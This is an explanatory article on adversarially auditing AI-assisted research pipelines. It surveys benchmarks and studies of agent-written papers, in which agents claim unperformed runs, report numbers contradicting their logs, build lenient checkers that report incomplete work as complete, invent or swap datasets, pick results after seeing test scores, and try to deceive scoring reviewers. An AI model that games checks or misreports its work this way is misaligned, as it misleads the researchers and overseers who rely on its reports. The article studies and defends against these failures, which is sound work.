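# Adversarial auditing of AI-assisted research pipelines

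## What auditing an automated research pipeline means

In adversarial auditing, a separate person or AI agent is assigned to find what is wrong with a piece of research and can open the files behind it. AI agents are language models that run programs, read files and choose their own next step, and they now do a good part of the work in some computational research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "autonomous research agent" for any such system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. Some systems carry out every stage, from idea to manuscript, so an early mistake can reach the paper before a person has looked at the step where it arose.

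The producer is the agent or system that does the research and writes it up. The auditor is a separate agent or person whose task is to find faults in the work.

### From question to paper

A research pipeline is the chain of steps that leads from a question to a paper. In an invented example, a city that runs a bicycle-hire scheme wants to know whether weather data improve the forecast of the next day's hires. The producer first searches the literature for earlier forecasting studies. Its design compares two models, one trained on calendar data alone and the other on calendar and weather data, by their average errors over three months held out of training. The data are two years of daily hire counts and the local weather station's records. The producer writes code that joins the two tables, trains the models and computes the errors. In the analysis, the calendar model's average error is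 400 hires a day and the weather model's is 340, so the paper reports that weather data reduce the forecast error by 15%.

Agents can now perform all of these steps if the experiment runs on a computer. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that starts from a human-written code template, then proposes ideas, searches the literature, edits and runs the code, plots the results and writes the paper, for less than $15 a paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) adds a version that writes its own starting code. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest system in this line, in which agents also turn a short research brief into an executable task and later design the baselines and the ablations (reruns that remove one component to see what it contributed).

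The decisions left to people are mostly which question to study and which direction to take when the work could go more than one way. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on copper–zinc catalysts that took several weeks and 13,679 tool calls. People intervened 16 times, nine of them to approve a change of direction or settle a question the system had referred to them. In *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), the scientist has a larger role and selects, edits or replaces the next hypothesis between rounds of research.

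Each run leaves a trace, the stored record of logs, code, intermediate files, outputs and the agent's messages. For the bicycle project, the trace would include every version of the script, the joined table, the training logs and the two error figures. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that a trace should link each claim to its evidence as well as log prompts and tool calls. Outsiders often receive only part of this record. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

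*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) defines a research agent as auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them (*E*(verify) ≪ *E*(generate)). A system fails if reviewers have to rerun the experiments or piece the reasoning together from logs. This strict standard is best read as a requirement for what the record contains. An auditor may still choose to rerun an analysis, but should not need to just to learn where a number came from.

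### Measuring an auditor

To score an auditor, researchers need work whose errors they already know. They usually plant the errors, which means inserting them on purpose, for example by changing the 15% in the bicycle paper to 25% or by moving a test month into the training data.

Suppose an auditor reads 100 claims, of which 20 contain a planted error and 80 are sound. It flags 24 claims, 16 with planted errors and 8 that are sound.

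| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real errors that the auditor finds | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| Precision | Share of the auditor's findings that are real errors | 16 of 24 = 67% |
| False alarm rate | Share of sound items that the auditor wrongly flags | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R): 2PR / (P + R) | 0.73 |

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. An auditor that flagged all 100 claims would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. The ordinary average of these is 0.60, but F1 is 0.33.

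Precision also depends on how many errors there are to find. On 100 claims with only 5 errors, the same auditor will find 4 of the errors and raise 9 or 10 false alarms, so its precision drops to about 30% although the auditor is no worse. A test set with many planted errors therefore overstates the precision an auditor would have on work with fewer errors. The original work may also contain errors that nobody planted, and a scorer who assumes the rest is correct will count their discovery as false alarms.

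Queen and colleagues report an F1 of 96.5% for an auditor that looked for errors they had inserted. Fei and colleagues report that recall rose from 10 of 16 flaws to 15 of 16 when they gave the system a running account of its own scientific hypotheses. The size of that gain is uncertain because, with only 16 flaws, each additional one found raises recall by about six percentage points.

### What makes an audit adversarial

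An audit is adversarial when the auditor is assigned to refute the work, reads its artefacts (code, data, logs and result files) rather than the producer's summary of them, and gains nothing by approving it.

The auditor's instructions define its task. Fei and colleagues told theirs, "Assume it may be cutting corners or reporting broken results; prove whether it is." To keep the audit fair, they also told it never to flag a result merely because it differs from an expected value. Some limit like this is necessary because an agent told to find fault can always find something to object to.

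In their catalyst project, for example, the producer wanted to rank several crystal faces by a computed energy. Calculations of this type sample the behaviour of electrons on a grid of points. The auditor noticed that the grids differed from face to face, so the ranking might reflect the grids rather than the metal, and it required a rerun with a uniform density of points. The ranking held, but the inconsistent grids were still a defect, and uniform density became a standing requirement for later calculations.

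Yang, Li and Li (2026), in *ARIS*, let the producer give the auditor only file paths and the objective of the review. They argue that a reviewer who started from a summary would be judging the producer's framing. In the bicycle project, an auditor would find little to object to in the summary, according to which weather data cut the error by 15% on months the model had not seen. But the script loads the weather that the station measured on the day being forecast, which nobody has the evening before. The 15% therefore holds only for someone who knows tomorrow's weather exactly. This is a hidden constraint, a condition that a result depends on but that neither the task nor the paper states.

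Designers disagree about whether the auditor should see the producer's own messages. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) gives the auditor committed files but not the prompts or the reasoning. Dong and Chen present this isolation as a precaution and concede that they have not shown that it closes a real channel of influence. In Fei and colleagues' design, the auditor reads the full record of what the agent did and wrote, partly to catch shortcuts.

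A human critic who will be a co-author gains from approving a paper because they want it to appear. An agent's gain from approval depends on how the system works. In ARIS, the loop of criticism and revision can end once the reviewer's score passes a threshold, by default 6 out of 10, and no critical items remain. Yang and colleagues warn that producers will try to deceive the reviewer to raise the score quickly, so they added separate checks of the evidence. Dong and Chen use access rights to keep the parties apart, so that the auditor cannot change the research files and the producer cannot change the audit reports. A person outside the loop writes the rules.

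These conditions separate an audit from two more familiar kinds of check.

| | Self-review | Peer review or a scoring reviewer | Adversarial audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The producer | A person or model outside the project, or a reviewing model built into it | An agent or person separate from the producer |
| What they read | Their own draft, with their own reasoning at hand | Mainly the manuscript | Code, data, logs, results and manuscript |
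| Task | Improve the draft | Judge whether the paper merits acceptance | Refute the work |
| Output | A revised draft | Scores, comments and a decision | Specific faults, with the evidence for each |

Self-review would probably make the bicycle paper read better, and a scoring reviewer might rate it as clear and useful, or as not very original. But neither kind of review gives much reason to check which day's weather the script loads.

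### Systemic blind spots

An auditor can open the right file and still miss the problem. Suppose the design specifies only "weather". The data step takes the station's records, the code joins them to the hires by date, and the analysis compares the right months. A scripted check, which is ordinary code with no language model, confirms that no day appears in both the training and the test data. The auditor, working from a list of common faults, looks for the same overlap and finds none. Both checks miss the assumption behind every step, that a day's weather is available when the forecast is made.

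This is a systemic blind spot, an error that recurs because every step, including the check, relies on the same assumption. The error will return if the team reuses the pipeline to forecast ice-cream sales or hospital admissions. The cause may lie outside the models, in a data set, a template or a checklist that people wrote. Dong and Chen call their human-written rulebook the quality ceiling of their protocol, because the auditor has no authority to block work on grounds that the rules do not cover. They separately conjecture that models with similar training overlook the same errors.

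Repeating the same audit does little to catch such an error. High recall on planted errors doesn't show that the audit would catch it either, because whoever plants the errors chooses kinds they already know about. A check that doesn't rely on the assumption has a better chance. For the bicycle project, that would mean rerunning the model on the weather forecasts issued the evening before. Fei and colleagues' auditor similarly recomputes key conclusions with a different simulation method.

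### Where the practice comes from

Red teaming was originally a military practice in which, according to FORRT's *Red Teams*, one group attacks something and another defends it. Science has a related tradition, adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design experiments together, if necessary with an arbiter whom both trust and who keeps the records. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described his own experience of it in *Adversarial Collaboration*. He thought that theorists tend, without fully realising it, to plan experiments that favour their own view, and an opponent pushes for the experiments they would have avoided. Unlike a red team, each side in such a collaboration has a theory to defend.

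In 2020 the psychologist Daniël Lakens proposed in *Nature* that researchers invite outsiders to criticise each phase of a project and perhaps pay them for each error they find, as software companies do with hackers. *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) describes a trial in which five critics each received $200 and had three weeks to examine all the materials, data and code of a psychology study that was ready for submission. Each critical error also earned a donation to charity. The organisers did not offer co-authorship because it would have created a conflict of interest. The critics filed 107 reports, in which a neutral arbiter found 18 unique critical issues, five of them major. The researchers held back their manuscript and began a new study. Lakens and Tiokhin conclude from this single case only that this kind of review can be done.

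Ding and colleagues recount that Adam, a robot scientist that worked on yeast genetics in the 2000s, belonged to an early line of machines that logged hypotheses and their provenance in machine-readable form. The AI Scientist of 2024 instead had a built-in reviewer that read the text of the finished PDF and returned scores, strengths, weaknesses and a decision to accept or reject. Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on 500 conference papers by comparing its decisions with the conference's actual decisions.

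Yamada and colleagues later reported that their version performed as well as human reviewers. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers, was 66%, the same as for human reviewers. But the automated reviewer was more lenient. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected and turned down 17% of those the conference had accepted. For human reviewers, in an earlier experiment with other papers, the figures were 17% and 52%. This leniency would be a serious fault in an auditor. The comparison also measures agreement with conference decisions, and conferences reject papers for many reasons besides error.

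The 2026 system of Lange and colleagues separates scoring from auditing. Scripted checks test whether the paper's claims link to their sources. In every round of revision, an independent audit agent searches a read-only copy of the files for numbers, comparisons or conclusions that overstate or contradict the data. A separate, optional reviewer assesses framing and clarity. All of this happens inside the system that produces the paper. In Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed that journals and conferences themselves audit the logs and code behind AI-generated research.

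## The errors these pipelines make

An automated pipeline can go wrong in all the ways human research can, from a mistyped formula to a badly chosen question. The errors that matter most to an auditor leave the finished paper looking normal. A reader of the bicycle paper sees a 15% improvement and a tidy methods section, but can't tell from the paper whether the producer ran the experiments described, or how many attempts it made before it reported one.

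### How the errors arise

The clearest error is a claim of work that was never done. The bicycle paper might state that the producer trained each model ten times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training), while the logs contain a single run. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example if the producer drafts the methods section from its plan, has trouble with the runs, and doesn't correct the text. The producer's instructions may also make such claims more likely. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of academic integrity in AI scientist systems, includes an agent prompt that forbids asking questions and "stopping or giving up due to errors, missing data, or uncertainty". If a file is missing, an agent with these instructions has to make an assumption and carry on, and the reader may never learn of the assumption if the agent doesn't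 report it.

Numbers in the paper can also differ from those in the logs. The text gives the weather model's error as 340 hires a day, but the result file gives 352, perhaps because the producer reran the experiment after writing the paragraph. Agents seem to make up numbers less often than they mix up real ones. Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues examined in *Beyond fabrication* (2026) were in the agents' files, but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run.

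Test data can leak into training directly, as when a faulty join puts one of the three test months into the training table. It can also leak less obviously, through the producer's choices. If the producer tries twenty settings of the weather model and keeps the one with the lowest error on the test months, it has used those months to choose the model, even though no test row entered the training data. The model's error on those months will then probably be lower than its error on new ones.

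A flattering metric is harder to call an error, because the metric may be a reasonable one. Suppose the weather model has the lower average error but does worse on the busiest days, when the city runs out of bicycles. A producer that computes both figures and then builds the paper around the average has chosen its metric to suit the result. Average error would be a fair test if the producer had chosen it before the first run. The auditor therefore needs to know when the producer chose the metric, as well as which one it chose.

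Reporting only the best of many runs can make chance variation look like improvement. Suppose weather data make no difference, both models have a true average error of 400 hires, and the result varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the best of 20 runs will have an error that averages about 19 hires below the true value. A paper that compares this run with a typical run of the calendar model will report an improvement of nearly 5% that does not exist, even though every number in it came from an actual run.

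Silent reduction of scope usually begins with a practical difficulty. For example, the task calls for two years of data, but the full run is slow, so the producer uses six months. Researchers often cut experiments down, and doing so is only a limitation if the paper discloses it. It is an error if the paper still gives the impression that the experiment used two years of data.

Papers can also keep conclusions that their results contradict. Agents revise papers piece by piece, so if a late rerun shrinks a gain from 15% to 3%, the agent may update the results table but not the abstract. In other cases the agent notices the conflict and explains it away. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 position paper by Eulig on AI scientists that defend general claims contradicted by their own data.

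### Into the Unknown

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of such errors in complete, agent-written papers. The team asked ten scientists, most with ties to US Department of Energy national laboratories, for research ideas that built on their own papers and that nobody had yet published. The scientists provided 15 research directions in quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and related fields, all of which an agent could pursue in code alone. Some involve developing a method that beats an existing one. About half are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

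The scientists also stated what a follow-up would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into a task specification and two marking schemes for each direction, and the scientists made 112 edits to these drafts. The specification gave the agents every condition in advance, including that numbers in the paper must trace to a log entry. Each agent had internet access, substantial computing power, no time limit, and the original paper with its code and data. If an agent ended its session without judging the work complete, the researchers relaunched it, up to five times.

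Nine agents each attempted all 15 directions, which gave 135 submissions of paper, code and logs. A valid submission had to meet three conditions:

- Integrity: the work contains no fabrication or unverifiable claims.
- Completeness: the paper, code and records include everything the task required.
- Sufficiency: the results clear the bar that the scientist set.

Another AI agent, running GPT-6 Astra, judged every submission four times. An item counted as passed only if it passed in at least three of those runs, and a submission met a condition only if it passed every item under that condition.

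None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. The only complete submission, from GPT-6 Astra, also passed on integrity, but like all the others it did not meet the scientist's standard.

| Agent | Submissions that passed integrity (of 15) | Integrity items passed | Completeness and sufficiency items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
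| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 54% | 44% |

Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into seven categories, and one submission could fall into several. Most failures were mismatches between what the agent did and what it wrote. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed. Held-out data influenced development in 23 submissions, 21 drew misleading comparisons or conclusions, and 15 misreported the baseline method's results. Crude faking was rare, with only two submissions presenting hard-coded values as computed results.

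These counts depend heavily on the judge. Lee and colleagues tested it by sending each original author three anonymised agent-written papers. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal, but agreement was weaker on broader questions of quality. The scientists assessed the papers as reviewers would, so the exercise provides little evidence about the integrity verdicts, which depend on code and logs. When the judge marked 52 submissions four times each, it gave the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of them.

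The judge also runs on the same model as the agent that came first. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another company re-mark 30 of the submissions, and it passed twice as many. Both judges ranked the agents in the same order by developer, but the sample was too small to establish or rule out favouritism. The exact failure rate is uncertain, but if the doubling held across the whole benchmark, 42 submissions would pass on integrity and 93 would still fail.

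### What went wrong during the runs

To see where the failures came from, Lee and colleagues examined the traces of 64 submissions from seven of the nine agents, leaving out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. An AI agent searched for three behaviours the researchers had defined in advance, and three of the authors checked its findings. Lenient self-verification, in which an agent treats a limited check as proof that it has met a broader requirement, appeared in 58 traces. The other six all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

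In one of the 58, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of expected runs from that script. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started, and the agent kept relying on the checker in later reviews. Checking against the original plan would have exposed the gap.

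Claude Opus 4.8, working on a model of molecular energies, searched its paper for compilation errors and leftover placeholder text, found none, and reported that every check had passed. Much later, it found that a table listed only 17 of the 27 features its method used. It wrote that reading the whole text had revealed nine substantive errors that its searches could not find.

Insufficient backtracking appeared in 34 traces. The agent recognises that it has missed a requirement but writes up the shortfall instead of trying another approach. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's new method for a materials problem beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost on the full dataset and on all three additional materials. After substantial attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged these results and wrote the paper anyway. This is a poor way to pursue a research goal, but it isn't dishonest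 if the paper reports the losses.

The researchers found self-directed scope reduction in 21 traces. In one of them, a task on automated experiments called for ten runs of every method, but Claude Opus 4.8 ran one of the baselines only once. This was sensible, because that baseline gives the same answer every time, but the agent then falsely recorded that all five methods had ten runs. An auditor should report the false statement and also state that it doesn't affect the result.

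### Selection and judgement

None of Lee and colleagues' seven integrity categories specifically covers picking the best of many runs. The clearest recent case of this is in InnovationEval, an evaluation by Owen that the research organisation Epoch AI published in October 2026. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents made many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that went beyond the scope of the task.

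Picking the best run separately for each dataset is especially misleading. Lucky and unlucky runs on different datasets would normally partly cancel out in the average, but here the producer keeps a lucky run every time, so the average is inflated too. The auditor has to count the runs that the paper leaves out, because tracing each reported number to its run will only show that the run exists and the number is correct.

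Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked at a different weakness. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate computing credits. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results, acting as conference reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Its advantage is that the agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

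The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They proposed directions close to the original authors', then rejected the hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. The papers presented these weak negative results as substantial findings. David Africa, one of the graders, wrote that "the results seem clearly a result of post hoc choices," in a review quoted in R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

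Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures: poor judgement of what is publishable, uncreative responses to design flaws, failure to back out of dead ends, poor awareness of time and budget, and drift from the instructions. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours, never fundamentally changed course afterwards, and spent less than half of their model budget. They had AI reviewers criticise their drafts, which identified many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. According to R&D World, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports.

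Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an agent had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model reproduced nearly all the failures, so a quirk of the original set-up is a less likely explanation. The result is good evidence that these agents could produce a competently engineered paper with little scientific value, but it doesn't show how often they would.

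### Errors that leave a consistent record

Some errors create a conflict between two parts of the record, such as a number in the paper that contradicts the result file, and an auditor can find these by comparison. Other errors leave the paper, the code and the logs in full agreement. This may happen when a paper accurately reports a weak test run on too little data.

Suppose the producer of the bicycle paper downloads records from a weather station in another city with the same name. The paper gives the station's identification number, the code loads that station's file, and the reported error figures are correct for that data. An auditor who compares the paper with the trace will find nothing wrong, because the paper accurately describes the data it used. To discover that the study used the wrong dataset, someone would have to look up the station or notice that it recorded snow in a week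 when the intended city was warm.

| Error | What can reveal it |
|---|---|
| Claim of work never done | No run in the logs corresponds to the claim |
| Number that contradicts the logs | The result file for that experiment |
| Leakage of test data | Code that lets test data into training or into the choice of model |
| Flattering metric | Other metrics in the result files, and the date of the choice |
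| Best of many runs | More runs in the logs than in the paper |
| Silent reduction of scope | The task or plan, compared with the runs |
| Conclusion kept after contrary results | Later results, compared with the abstract and discussion |
| Wrong dataset, honestly described | Knowledge of the subject, or a check against an outside source |
| Test too weak for its conclusion | A judgement about what evidence the question needs |

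The division is not perfectly sharp. Selective reporting leaves a consistent record if the agent never logs its discarded runs. An auditor can tell that the producer chose a flattering metric only if the producer also computed the alternatives or a dated plan names a different metric. Some tasks in *Into the Unknown* therefore required the agent to record its method and its tolerance for error in a file timestamped before the validation runs.

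A paper can accurately report what is in its logs and still be scientifically wrong, so passing an integrity check does not establish that the science is sound. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, 21 submissions passed on integrity, but none met the scientist's bar. Some of these were honest failures to reach a hard target, which is not an error.

### What the failure rates imply for supervised research

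*Into the Unknown* reports a failure rate of 84% for papers that agents wrote alone, which is not an estimate of the share of AI-assisted papers that are unreliable. The rule was also strict, because a submission failed if it missed a single item. An agent with a 98% chance of passing each of 20 independent items would pass all 20 only about two times in three. The strictness explains only part of the result, however. When Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold to 90% of the items, the three best agents passed on integrity in 31 of their 45 submissions, but the other six agents still passed in none.

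The average also combines agents with very different failure rates. On these tasks, the rate was 4 in 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 15 in 15 for Claude Opus 4.8. The average doesn't measure harm either, since an item can fail over a detail that changes no conclusion.

People can intervene long before a paper exists, as they did in Fei and colleagues' catalyst project. On the first day, a supervisor could have told the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study to use larger datasets. A supervisor could also have compared Claude Fable 5's launch script with its plan and noticed that the script left out four experiments. But a supervisor who reads only drafts and summaries is in much the same position as the reader of the bicycle paper. The most common integrity failures in the benchmark were mismatches between the paper and the files behind it, so supervision will remove them only if someone opens the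 files or runs a check that reads them.

Neither the benchmark nor the case study ran the same tasks with and without a supervisor, so the size of the benefit from supervision is unknown. Companies' own figures on supervised work don't measure this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' unaided success on the company's internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and it describes people as still central to the work. Success ranged from 25% for writing the code that serves models to users to 79% for monitoring training runs. These figures estimate how often an agent finishes a task, and a finished task can still contain a leak or a misattributed number.

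## What the auditor can see

An auditor can find an error only if it leaves evidence in a file the auditor can open. Two equally skilled auditors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same paper if one has only the manuscript and the other has every file from the run.

### Levels of access

There are roughly four levels of access, and each includes everything in the rows above it.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it could find in the bicycle project |
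|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Check the arithmetic, and compare the sections with each other and with outside knowledge | An abstract that claims a 15% gain when the results table shows 3% |
| Paper and result files | Compare each number with its file and look for results the paper omits | An error of 340 hires in the text and 352 in the file, or a poor score on the busiest days |
| Code, logs and data | Follow how the results came about | A test month in the training table, or one run where the paper claims ten |
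| Permission to rerun | Change a choice and see whether the result holds | A gain that disappears when the model has only the previous evening's weather forecast |

The levels don't rank errors by seriousness. The wrong weather station, for example, causes no conflict in the trace, but a reader can discover it from the paper alone. However, a paper contains only what the producer wrote, so an auditor who sees only the paper depends on the producer's honesty and care.

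Giving the auditor the result files takes little effort and can expose a serious contradiction. *From Fluent to Verifiable* describes a case in which The AI Scientist aimed to make neural network training more efficient without losing accuracy. It wrote in its manuscript that training efficiency had improved, although the new method needed 23% more arithmetic operations and 18% more time. An auditor with the goal and the result files could find this contradiction without reading any code.

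The code, logs and data reveal much more, but only about what the producer did. They don't contain the result of a test that a sound study needed but the producer never ran.

An auditor with permission to rerun an analysis can add a test that the original run left out. Queen and colleagues used DiscoveryAgent to study a class of genes in immune cells that are regulated by many other genes and influence many others. The system reported that this class was rich in potential drug targets. Researchers then used audit agents to repeat the analysis, adjusting for how thoroughly databases had annotated each gene, and only the link with small-molecule drugs remained. The original run had never considered annotation, so its files could not have shown how much of the finding depended on it.

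Queen and colleagues' auditor has two configurations because a rerun should not alter the record it tests. The read-only one can search the files and answer questions, but cannot edit the research or rerun it. The other can execute code, but it writes to a separate directory so nobody will mistake its scripts for the producer's.

A rerun that gives a different number does not prove the paper wrong. *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a test in which AI agents analysed one astronomical data set in 12 ways that the researchers had fixed in advance. The estimates of a spatial scale ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one of the 12 matched the published value of about 2.70. The decisive setting, a small correction to the measured positions of the stars, was in the paper, but the agents did not recognise its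 importance until they saw its effect on the result. An auditor with both the paper and the original code can look up which choice the original analysis used and then ask whether it was a good one.

### Four pitfalls in two AI scientist systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) directly tested how much an auditor gains from seeing more than the finished paper. They first looked for four methodological pitfalls in two open-source systems that can carry a machine-learning project from idea to manuscript. The systems were Agent Laboratory, which lets a person give feedback at any stage but can also run alone, and the second version of The AI Scientist, described by Yamada and colleagues.

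Luo and colleagues invented a new task because the models might have seen an existing task's data or usual solution during training. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted or rejected. Each rule combines several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red". The system under test has to develop a method that predicts the result.

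The first pitfall is choosing benchmarks (standard test sets) that make a method look good. Luo and colleagues built 20 benchmarks of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names to hide the difficulty, and shuffled their order in every run. Each system had to choose four and was shown a made-up "state-of-the-art" score for each benchmark, with higher scores for easier benchmarks. In a control condition, they removed these scores.

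Agent Laboratory picked the first four benchmarks on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, and it did so almost as often without the scores. Without the scores, The AI Scientist's choices were spread fairly evenly over the five levels of difficulty, with 18% at the easiest. With the scores, 47% were at the easiest level. A paper that reports results on four benchmarks would show neither pattern, because the reader doesn't see the other 16.

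The researchers tested for leakage by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would then agree with only about 80% or 70% of the test labels. A clearly higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels in training.

Neither system did this in 20 runs each, but both sometimes replaced the supplied data. In five runs, The AI Scientist reported accuracies above the ceiling, including 100% in three, after switching to a smaller sample or to data it had generated itself. The finished papers sometimes didn't disclose this. Agent Laboratory also replaced the data in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper. In one of those runs it invented a data set, according to its logs to speed up the work, and reported an accuracy of 66%. This was below the ceiling of 70%, so the score alone would not have aroused suspicion.

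The metric test needed two measures that were equally reasonable but could be made to disagree. Luo and colleagues defined a shape-weighted accuracy,

SWA = Σ *C*(*i*) · correct(*i*) / Σ *C*(*i*),

where *C*(*i*) is the number of different shapes in sequence *i*, and correct(*i*) is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A colour-weighted accuracy works the same way with colours. By flipping labels only among the sequences with the most shapes or the most colours, the researchers could push down one measure more than the other. A system that wanted to flatter its method would report only the higher one.

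The researchers found no evidence of such deliberate selection. When the task description listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the 10 where it was the less favourable one. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist also often reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and used a measure of its own choice. An auditor who looked only for flattering metrics would miss this substitution, although it departs from the task just as much.

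The clearest failure was choosing results after seeing the test scores. Both systems generate several candidate experiments and use a language model to pick the one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They asked it to choose, then reversed only the test scores and asked again. A system that chose properly, using the validation scores, would make the same choices both times.

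| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials. The AI Scientist went from never choosing the weakest candidate to choosing it about half the time because that candidate now had the highest test score. The fault lies in the selection step, which has access to the test results. The code for the reported experiment may be flawless, so an auditor also needs to see the discarded candidates, or at least the rule used to choose among the candidates.

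### Detection with and without the trace

Luo and colleagues then gave the resulting projects to a prompted language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to audit. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half with the pitfall and half without. The model answered yes or no to whether each project had the pitfall, once with the paper alone and once with the paper, logs and code. Both times, they told it which pitfall to look for and gave it written rules for recognising it.

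| Pitfall | Correct answers: paper alone → with logs and code | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Selection after seeing test results | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47% → 78% | 44% → 30% |

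With the paper alone, the auditor flagged 47% of the flawed projects and 44% of the sound ones, so it did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Access to the logs and code raised its F1 from 0.48 to 0.75, making it useful but far from reliable. It still flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had the pitfall, more than three in four of its flags would be false alarms.

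The improvement also differed by type of flaw. For leakage, the false alarm rate fell by more than half, presumably because the code often shows whether test data reached the training set. For selection after the fact, recall doubled but false alarms did not fall. Logs can show that a system tried several candidates, but the auditor still has to judge whether the reporting was improper.

Part of the gap follows from how the researchers built the test. Leakage and metric misuse were too rare in the systems' own output, so the researchers planted both in existing projects. For leakage, they describe changing the code and the logs to match, but mention no change to the paper. If the papers were unchanged, they contained no trace of the planted error, and no auditor could have done better than chance from the paper alone. Real leakage can also leave a paper looking normal, so the result is still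 meaningful, but the size of the gap depends partly on the choice of errors. The comparison also has no condition with logs but no code, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The auditor was a small model from May 2025. Current models would probably make better use of the logs and code, but they can't make up for what a paper leaves out. The result for the paper alone should therefore change less with newer models than the result with logs and code.

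The study has since been peer reviewed, and *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) again concludes that the manuscript alone is insufficient. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports Shah as saying that the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected. That goes further than the preprint, which documents invented data sets and selective choice but doesn't claim that the agents intended to deceive. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told reporters that the findings were worth taking seriously and that such systems come with warnings that people must oversee every stage.

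### A trace built for auditing

Even full access can be of little use if the evidence is hard to find. A long project may leave tens of thousands of lines of code and many versions of the same result. Queen and colleagues designed DiscoveryAgent's trace with this problem in mind. The system works in rounds, each devoted to one hypothesis. A round consists of queries, and each query is a single task that a directing agent assigns to a specialised agent.

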